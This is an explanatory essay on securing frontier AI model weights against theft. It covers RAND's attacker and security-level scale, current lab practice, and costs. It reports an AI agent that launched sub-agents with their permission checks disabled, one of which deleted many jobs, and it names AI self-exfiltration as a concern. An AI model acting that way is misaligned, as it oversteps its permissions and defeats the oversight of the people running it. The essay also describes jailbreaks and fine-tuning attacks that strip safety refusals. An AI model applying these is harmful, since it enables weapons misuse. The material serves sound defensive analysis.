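# Requirements to protect AI model weights from theft: why different camps support them and where the agreement breaks

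## What are model weights, and what does it mean to require their protection?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training. A developer first chooses the model's structure, or architecture, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. Training then runs huge amounts of text and other data through the formula and adjusts the numbers until the outputs become useful. The final numbers are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission.

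People with quite different worries about AI have asked developers to protect model weights from criminals and foreign states, and some want this protection to be compulsory. A weight security requirement is a law, a contract condition or a company commitment that obliges a developer to protect weights to a stated standard. The difficulty of meeting it depends mostly on that standard. Ordinary office security is enough to keep out a casual intruder, but keeping out a determined intelligence service may take guarded rooms, isolated networks and years of building work.

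### What a thief gains, and what he still needs

RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, chose to focus on weights because producing them takes a lot of money, data and knowledge of how to train models. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Stealing the weights would give a rival an equally good model without having to assemble these resources.

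According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs two things. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), or under a cent per thousand words. The other is the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. In practice, the thief needs more. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable of its day) fill terabytes of storage, so the thief has to spread them over many specialised chips, find or write software that serves answers from them, and employ people who can keep the system running. States and large companies already have most of this, unlike hobbyists.

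A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision. When customers send questions to the developer's servers, the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. The developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's machines and cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

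### Other ways that capability spreads

Weight theft means copying weights without the developer's permission, whether by an outsider or an employee. A model's capabilities can also spread beyond its developer in other ways, and a rule against theft does little to prevent some of them.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its hosts. Customers use closed models through an application programming interface (API), which receives their questions and returns the model's answers. One developer told VentureBeat, for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it works this way so that weights and source code "remain controlled". RAND notes that after an open release, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. A requirement to protect the weights of some class of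 models therefore also prohibits publishing them, unless it makes an exception, and this has led to a dispute over open release.

In distillation, a rival sends a closed model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The second model has its own weights and gains some of the first model's capability, without anyone copying the first model's files. RAND nonetheless includes distillation in the methods of attack it lists, because its report covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. It is clearer to treat distillation separately from weight theft, because isolating a server does nothing against a customer who only reads answers, whereas capping the number of queries per account might help.

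Algorithmic insights are know-how about training methods that lets a rival build a comparable model without stealing weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares what a thief gains from stealing each. Stolen weights can be used immediately, with no further research. A stolen training method doesn't give the thief a model, but it may improve every model he trains later, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who steals weights can also gain some algorithmic insights, because the file reveals part of how the developer built the model.

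For security, the difference in form between weights and insights matters more than the difference in value. A weight file is large and can sit in one place. An insight may live in code, in documents and in the heads of dozens of people, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some insights. Weights attract security requirements in large part because they are what a developer can most plausibly lock up. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw numbers, so a developer can let them use it through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

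### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The RAND report of 2024 supplies most of the vocabulary for arguing about how strong the lock should be. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for real break-ins that used each technique. They arrived at 38 attack vectors, an attack vector being one technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

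- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a second, less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI software, where RAND places distillation
- gaining access to isolated networks, or eavesdropping on signals
- physical intrusion, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
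- tampering with suppliers of software, equipment or services
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired

Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences is still exposed if one of its engineers can be bribed.

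RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on the people, time and money they have, and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it.

| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Typical members | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
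| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, disgruntled staff, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
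| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in bands of 20 points. For finding an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the specialised software on which models train and run, the scores across the five classes are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. An amateur might therefore succeed less than 20 percent of the time and a top state more than 80 percent. RAND used these two figures when it announced the study.

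That 80 percent is the estimated chance that a top state succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security, not a leading developer. "Success" means completing a step that helps the attacker towards the weights, and many more steps may remain. Each score also describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If five amateurs each had a 20 percent chance and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 67 percent of the time. The scores are rounded expert judgements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed much less about states, where the stakes are highest, than about amateurs and criminals, so the estimates for states are the least reliable.

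Criminals have little chance of succeeding with eight of the attack vectors, but a state operation at the OC4 level has a real chance. These vectors include planting a job candidate and picking up the signals that hardware leaks as it runs. A developer can reach SL3 without worrying much about them.

### What the levels ask of a developer

RAND defines each security level by the attacker a system can likely thwart, so an SL3 system can likely thwart an OC3 attacker. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND's researchers estimate to be the minimum for achieving that result. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it.

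SL1 consists of security measures that a competent office would take anyway. Staff log in with more than a password, and new employees get basic security training. The company updates its software regularly, keeps sensitive data internal, and encrypts the weights as best it can. SL2 consists of the same measures, carried out thoroughly, plus outside reviews.

At SL3, the developer starts to treat its own employees as a possible threat. It moves the weights to centrally managed storage on dedicated devices. Authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and some actions need approval from more than one person. The developer monitors sensitive interactions, runs an insider-threat programme, pays a skilled outside team to try to break in, and keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails.

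SL4 adds hardware protections, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. An answer to a question is a few kilobytes, while the weights are terabytes, so a low enough limit lets answers through but makes theft slow. At one megabyte per second, one terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts strongly disagreed about this measure. Some thought it was incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

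At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. No one enters the facility unsupervised. The developer makes its hardware and software itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source, protects the weights as the US government protects its most closely held secrets, and maintains eight independent layers of security. RAND claims only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies to get there. The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

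RAND's benchmarks are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". This caution is justified because a loose rule lets a developer comply and remain insecure, while a rigid one can divert a security team from fixing its real weak points to meeting formal requirements. The experts also disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Better drafting can't resolve this disagreement, so a statute requiring SL5 would set a goal that may be impossible to meet.

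SL3 is further along. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns that level into 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. RAND's researchers think a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. Because an auditor can check such a list, SL3 is much more practical to require than it was in 2024. It covers organised crime and insiders, but not yet state attackers.

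### Three camps and two fears about racing

Those who want weights protected fall into roughly three camps. The misuse-focused camp fears that criminals, terrorists or hostile states would use a stolen model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that no developer could stop them. The national-security camp fears that a rival state, usually China, would steal a capability that it could not yet build. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, belongs to this camp. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her view that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The misalignment-focused camp fears AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It wants to keep such systems away from careless operators and to stop them from copying their own weights out of the developer's control,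 which is called self-exfiltration.

The camps are defined by their arguments, so one person can belong to several. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, for example, Arnold (2025) cites control and alignment problems and malicious actors, and gives at least equal weight to the possibility that China develops advanced general AI first.

That last worry, about losing a race, is often confused with a worry about race dynamics. People who fear losing the race want their own side to stay ahead; in Arnold's view, a Chinese win would bring Beijing "a strategic monopoly on global power". The pressure to stay ahead is what concerns people who fear race dynamics, because they think it makes every competitor less cautious, including the leader. Security is one of the things that competitors cut. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of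 the same Financial Times story, reports that security experts trace the companies' weak protection partly to trade-offs made to remain competitive.

People with either fear favour better protection of model weights. They disagree about how to use a lead, which is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. If good security preserves a six-month lead, people with the first fear may want to use that time to extend it, while people with the second may want to use it for testing and slowing down.

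### The no-regret claim

If people who disagree this much can all support weight security, it begins to look like a no-regret measure, meaning a policy whose benefits exceed its costs whichever of the competing accounts of AI risk is true. This is a stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires only that benefits exceed costs on average, after weighting each account by its probability. A policy that would save the world if one account is true, but waste a moderate sum if any other is, may be an excellent bet. It still fails the no-regret test, because the money will have been wasted if the first account is false.

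Agreement among the camps is some evidence for the claim, but far from proof. The camps could all be underrating the same drawback, such as slower research. They could also leave out people who think the main danger is control of AI by a few companies, and who might see a rule that keeps weights secret as a harm in itself.

"Weight security" covers policies that differ widely in cost. Multifactor authentication costs a developer very little and probably pays for itself by any camp's reasoning, including a purely commercial one. An isolated network with supervised access costs a great deal, and its value depends on how likely a top state is to try to steal the weights, how much damage would follow, and whether the isolation would hold. For two of the three camps, protection strong enough to matter means protection against states. The claim that needs testing is therefore that protection at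 that level is worth its cost by each camp's own reasoning.

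## How well are weights protected today, and what would better protection cost?

Public evidence suggests that AI developers are not close to being able to keep out states, so asking them to do so would be a substantial demand. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

The rating comes from two people the newspaper did not name, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. One critic, Brianna Rosen, told the Financial Times on the record that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta quotes her. Rosen is a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security practices. She is now research director at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and wants the government more involved in the labs' security,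 which is a reason to check her view against other evidence but not to dismiss it.

Greek outlet newmoney's account of the *Financial Times* story describes the rating as an estimate of how well the companies' systems would hold up, not a finding that anyone has stolen a model. The rating also doesn't show which controls a company lacks. SL3 is a long list of controls, and a company "just below" it might lack a few minor ones or one that matters a great deal.

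Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, another Greek account, reports the companies' replies. OpenAI said that the security of its models is a core priority and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI, but a company with almost any rating could say the same. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to deal with advanced state threats.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic had made much the same concession four months earlier, in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company admitted that its protections are not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers who use advanced methods. According to a cybersecurity blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the current protections follow Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. They aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated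 insiders or states that combine several zero-days (software flaws not yet known to the software's maker). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

Anthropic's admission that its security falls short is good evidence about its own systems, because a company has commercial reasons to overstate its security and few to understate it. The admission is weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks better if the whole industry shares it.

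ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names and draw similar lines between criminals and states, but SL3 covers insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic's standard once excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic changed it in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still miss SL3, which may be part of what Rosen had in mind.

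The word "insider" is also ambiguous. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on an online forum, points out that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also rent out data centres in which AI models run, so one of their engineers might be able to reach the machines that hold Anthropic's weights. Anthropic has promised to stop that engineer if he counts as a corporate spy, but not if he counts as a sophisticated insider. The second reading makes the promise much weaker, and a rule with the same wording would have the same gap.

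Anthropic has serious controls, and ai.rud.is lists ten. Several of them ensure that one stolen password is not enough to reach the weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, staff use physical security keys, users of privileged cloud accounts must verify their identity again every hour, and machines run only approved programs. Other controls restrict where data can go, including a limit on how fast it can leave the network. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. The secrecy is sensible, since a public list of weak points would help thieves, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

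One incident in the August report shows how a monitoring gap can persist inside a well-defended company. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, not its monitoring. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Nobody was stealing weights, but a thief using the same gap would presumably avoid the kind of deletion that alerted Anthropic.

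Babel's *FT*, a July 2025 Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, describes an OpenAI policy of "information tenting", under which only members of a project may discuss it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before talking about it in shared office space. OpenAI also moved much of its own technology onto systems with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked every outside connection it had not specifically approved.

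Some of this resembles what RAND asks for at the upper levels. But the levels are cumulative, so a company can take several advanced measures and still fall short of SL3 because it has neglected a more basic one.

### The record of thefts

Although these defences are incomplete, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, reported no known, publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025.

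This seems to conflict with RAND's count of one or two leading models that had leaked by 2024, but a model can leak without anyone breaking into the company. In the best-known case, which counts as theft only in the broad sense, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted them online.

The accounts of the December 2026 story do not report a new theft. Anthropic disclosed the closest recent incident in August. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that no one reached the weights. Containing it that quickly would have helped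 very little if the contractors had copied the weights.

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, made a stronger claim in its 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*. Drawing on conversations with unnamed insiders, it said that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. The insiders may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they said, and a data centre can be vulnerable without anyone having stolen weights from it. In its best-known complaint against a Chinese company, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which requires only a model's answers, not its weights.

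The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and one that does has reasons to keep quiet. A state that runs a stolen model for its own purposes has no reason to announce it. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 20 percent, and the chance that the public would hear about such a theft at 30 percent. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 15 percent. These figures are invented, but any low chance of disclosure would also lower the estimate only slightly. The public record is compatible with defences that have worked, with states that have not yet tried very hard, and with thefts that no one has reported.

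### What the upper levels would add

RAND warned in 2024 that if AI systems improved quickly over the next few years, developers would need to start investing in security immediately. Four kinds of measure would close most of the gap between current practice and protection against states, but there are few firm timetables for them. RAND's estimate of six to 12 months for SL3 is a useful starting point, because the higher levels add slower work.

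Reducing the number of people with access to the weights is the quickest change to make. A developer can withdraw permissions in weeks, but staff still need to work on the model, so it also needs tools that let them do so without handling the weights directly. Building good tools probably takes months. Anthropic included such tools in the security plans it published in October 2024, along with access that expires and decoy files of fake weights that raise an alarm when someone touches them.

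Better protection makes daily work harder. An engineer who has to repair a failed training run at night must first find a colleague to approve access. Researchers who study the numbers inside a model need to read them, so restricting access hinders their research. Compartments like OpenAI's tents also stop people from learning what other teams have already tried.

An **isolated, or air-gapped, network** has no connection to outside networks. Staff bring in software updates and training data through a controlled checkpoint, and results leave the same way. Researchers may have to travel to the site. A developer could disconnect an existing cluster fairly quickly, but to make it useful again, the developer would have to rebuild inside the network whatever staff had accessed over the internet. If the site is unsuitable, the developer has to plan and build another, which usually takes years.

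Of the four measures, isolation probably slows research most. AI research depends on many short experiments, and each one may need a new software package, a new dataset or help from someone elsewhere. According to World Journal, Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would slow the fine-tuning and improvement of models and have a real economic cost. Isolation also doesn't protect the copies that serve customers, and a thief will go after those.

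Even a developer that guards its own building perfectly can install a chip, cable or piece of software that someone tampered with earlier in the supply chain. Anthropic's 2024 plans included scanning all incoming software packages and buying staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers. SL5 goes much further, requiring supply chain controls for all hardware and software. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so most developers would have to persuade suppliers to change how they work, then inspect the result. That takes years, and much of it is outside the developer's control.

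Research suffers because staff can no longer install whatever software they like. A new software library may save a team a month of work, but that benefit disappears if security approval takes a month. The developer also can no longer buy computing power from whichever provider has some to spare. This matters because Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

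Hardware can guard the exposed copies of the weights that serve customers. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and only a protected part of the chip can decrypt them. The chip accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for reading out the weights, so an attacker who took over the surrounding server could question the model but not copy it. Banks already protect their cryptographic keys with devices that work on this principle.

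Keys are tiny, however, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and have to move constantly among many chips, so every link between those chips also needs protection. Some current chips have such features, but hardware that could withstand attacks by the most capable states would need new designs, and a new chip commonly takes several years to go from design to mass production. Once such hardware exists, it might affect ordinary customers only slightly. It would hinder researchers more, because a chip that hides the weights from thieves also hides them from people investigating why a model misbehaves.

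### How much time a data limit buys

A limit on outgoing data is cheaper than any of these, and its effect is easy to calculate. The time needed to steal a file over the network is its size divided by the amount of data allowed out each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file takes 100 days to steal. If the thief can compress it sixteenfold, as research on compression suggests might be possible, the theft takes about six days.

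To restore the 100 days, the developer would have to cut the limit sixteenfold as well, to 625 megabytes a day. If a typical answer takes up four kilobytes, the original limit allows 2.5 million answers a day and the lower one about 156,000, both far fewer than a popular chatbot needs.

The developer can spread its customers over many sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But then a thief who gets into 100 sites can take a hundredth of the file from each and finish in one day, even without compression. Breaking into 100 sites unnoticed is hard unless they all run the same software with the same flaw, which they may well do.

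This arithmetic may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. On an isolated research cluster, where little data needs to leave, a developer can set a very low limit at almost no cost. On a service with hundreds of millions of customers, a limit high enough to serve them may also let a thief steal the weights. No network limit stops an employee from walking out with a disk, so the developer also needs physical security.

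Even 100 days help only if someone is watching for theft during that time. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, as ai.rud.is reports, and also centrally monitors for unusual activity.

### Putting a price on slower research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". There is no sign that fear of weight theft prompted the decision, but it shows that a leading developer will accept a six-week delay for security.

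Isolated networks and restricted access are different because the burden recurs. If they slow research by 10 percent, the developer loses about five weeks of progress every year. People in some camps would welcome the slowdown, but for a developer or government that wants to stay ahead, it is a loss that can be compared with the harm from a theft.

If a developer has a six-month lead that a theft would wipe out, security that lowers the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points saves an average of 1.2 months of lead a year (20 percent of six months). If that security also slows development by 10 percent, the developer loses 1.2 months a year and should be indifferent to adopting it.

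These numbers are made up, and no one knows the real ones, but the comparison shows which facts matter. Stronger security is more worthwhile if the lead is longer or the thief more determined, and less so if it slows research more. Its value also depends on how much of the lead a theft destroys. That may be well under six months, because someone who steals one model does not automatically learn how to train the next. But the calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, which many people consider the main reason to protect it.

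If SL5 would slow work severely and theft is unlikely, it could fail the no-regret test even by the reasoning of people who care only about staying ahead. Limits on access and on outgoing data from research clusters pass much more easily because they impose so little burden.

### Can any developer keep out a top state?

All of this assumes that the money buys real protection. The RAND experts who doubted this for SL5 have a reasonable argument. A top-priority state operation can look for flaws in software, suppliers, buildings and staff all at once, and it needs only one way in. Keeping systems off the internet doesn't fully protect them either. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in about 2010 even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive.

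Anthropic gives reasons to expect weight theft to become a bigger problem. As ai.rud.is summarises them, developers keep adding data centres, which gives attackers more places to try, and AI models improve faster than companies' defences, which makes attackers more capable. Also, when developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, rivals who used to get what they wanted through an ordinary account have more reason to steal the weights. On this view, even a developer that keeps improving its security could become more vulnerable to theft.

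Those who are more hopeful can point out that weights are unusually easy to guard for a secret, because a thief has to get an enormous file out, which is slower and easier to notice than getting a small program into a plant, as Stuxnet's makers did. Developers have also had little help so far from the people who know most about state attackers. Rosen thinks they need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the US government. Anthropic, too, describes the task as one for companies and governments together. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, which suggests that Anthropic does not consider that level hopeless.

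The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. SL4 is meant to stop standard state operations, and little in the evidence suggests that a determined developer couldn't reach it. SL5 is meant to stop operations that cost a hundred times as much, and there are serious doubts about whether a developer could reach it. China could presumably mount either kind, so "secure against China" might mean SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly Beijing wants the model.

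I think both sides also put too much weight on whether a developer can keep a top state out for good. If a state makes two serious attempts a year, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it will succeed after seven or eight months on average. If the chance per attempt falls to 40 percent, the average rises to 15 months, and at 10 percent it rises to five years.

 

A state that keeps trying will probably get in eventually at any of these rates. But AI models age quickly, and a thief who succeeds after five years gets a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Security that eventually fails can therefore still be very useful if it delays the theft until the model is no longer valuable to the thief.

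## Why do people worried about misuse want weights protected?

People who fear misuse worry about what someone could do with a stolen model while it is still among the best available. A developer whose model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons uses safeguards to stop customers from getting that help. Most of these run on the developer's computers, so they don't work on a copy run elsewhere. The rest are built into the weights, and a thief can remove them with further training. If safeguards can fail in both these ways, a thief gets every dangerous skill the model has, without restrictions, and nobody can reverse the theft.

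### What happens to each safeguard

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some customers get around the refusals with wordings known as jailbreaks, so developers add classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor use and ban customers who break the rules, and they can correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

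| Safeguard | In a closed model | After theft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | The copy still refuses, until the thief removes this by further training |
| Classifiers | Separate models block dangerous questions and answers | The thief simply doesn't run them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The developer shuts out abusive customers | The thief needs no account |
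| Withdrawal | The developer fixes the model or switches it off | The copy stays as it was |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the same losses for open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A stolen model is just as hard to recall, although fewer people have it at first.

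Even a thief who doesn't remove the model's refusals gains a lot. On the developer's service, a jailbreak works only until someone notices it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of days to weeks for strengthening the classifiers against a new one. With a stolen copy, the thief can try any number of wordings unobserved, and a jailbreak that works will keep working.

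### Do refusals survive further training?

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt models to their own work, but it can also teach a model to stop refusing requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing.

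Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested the problem more systematically by tampering with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Seven were deliberate attacks, and two imitated a company innocently adapting a model to its needs. For each pairing of model and method, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings. They scored each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

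They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition and aimed only for harmfulness, one model's score fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model that impaired may comply with any request, but its answers are of little use.

With the condition in place, each of the 21 models still scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. These scores somewhat overstate the effect of tampering, because some models were not very safe to begin with (one scored 0.64 before any tampering). But even the kinds of training that weren't meant to cause harm made models more harmful.

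Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack while leaving the model useful. One published model with such a defence had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended version, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 18 percent instead of 45. A carefully tuned defence did much better against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore stop a careless user, but someone capable of stealing a frontier model would probably be more careful. Reports of stronger defences also need checking, because Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

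Most of the TamperBench models had eight billion weights or fewer, far below the size of a frontier model. The first checks on larger models found no sign that size makes a model more resistant. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under an attack that took the eight-billion-weight version to 0.83. OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss-120b before its release, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while it kept its abilities.

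They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, simulating an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The result was still less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. Further training removed the model's restraint much more easily than it added dangerous skill, so how much a theft matters for misuse depends mostly on what the model can already do.

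Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests, as a comparison. If a developer keeps such a version for testing, a thief who steals it would not need to remove any refusals. A weight security requirement that covers only the version on sale would not protect this more dangerous one.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have this weakness too. Many developers let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and researchers used OpenAI's to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This cost less than the Llama experiment, which is evidence against the claim in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that removing safeguards costs far less when weights are public. But a developer can screen the fine-tuning data customers submit, test the resulting model and close the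 service. Securing the weights preserves these options, but doesn't ensure that developers use them.

One safeguard that may partly survive theft is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and the thief has to supply the missing knowledge. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that filtering out biological hazards had made a model roughly ten times more resistant to tampering than earlier methods had. But OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

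### Why developers tie security to dangerous capabilities

If a model gives no real help with weapons or cyberattacks, its theft is mainly a commercial loss. Once a model can give such help, a developer that wants to sell it needs both safeguards on its service and protection for the weights, because people could otherwise get that help by stealing the weights or, as customers, by wording their requests cleverly. Developers therefore tend to adopt both together when tests show that a model may have become dangerous.

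Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The company's policy sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having found that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, but said it might return to the lower level if further tests allowed. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary ASL-2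 protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several other companies also added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Both halves of ASL-3 depend on a particular view of how an attack would happen. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that making a weapon such as a nerve agent takes a long time, fails often and requires many kinds of skill. In their view, a single fact, such as the agent's formula, adds little, and the danger comes from a model that gives expert answers to one question after another for as long as the project lasts.

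The service safeguards are meant to interrupt that help. Real-time classifiers block dangerous exchanges, though at first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate software checks for dangerous exchanges the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks that work across many questions. It also lets some vetted customers, who may need the blocked material for legitimate work, use the model without these classifiers. Testers found a few jailbreaks that might have been effective, and Anthropic says it identified fixes for them.

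A thief running the model on his own machines would get the long, uninterrupted help that the service safeguards are meant to prevent. For that reason, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls alongside the safeguards, and 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges in a policy footnote that if the weights are released, fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards so easily that they may be unable to pass their required tests.

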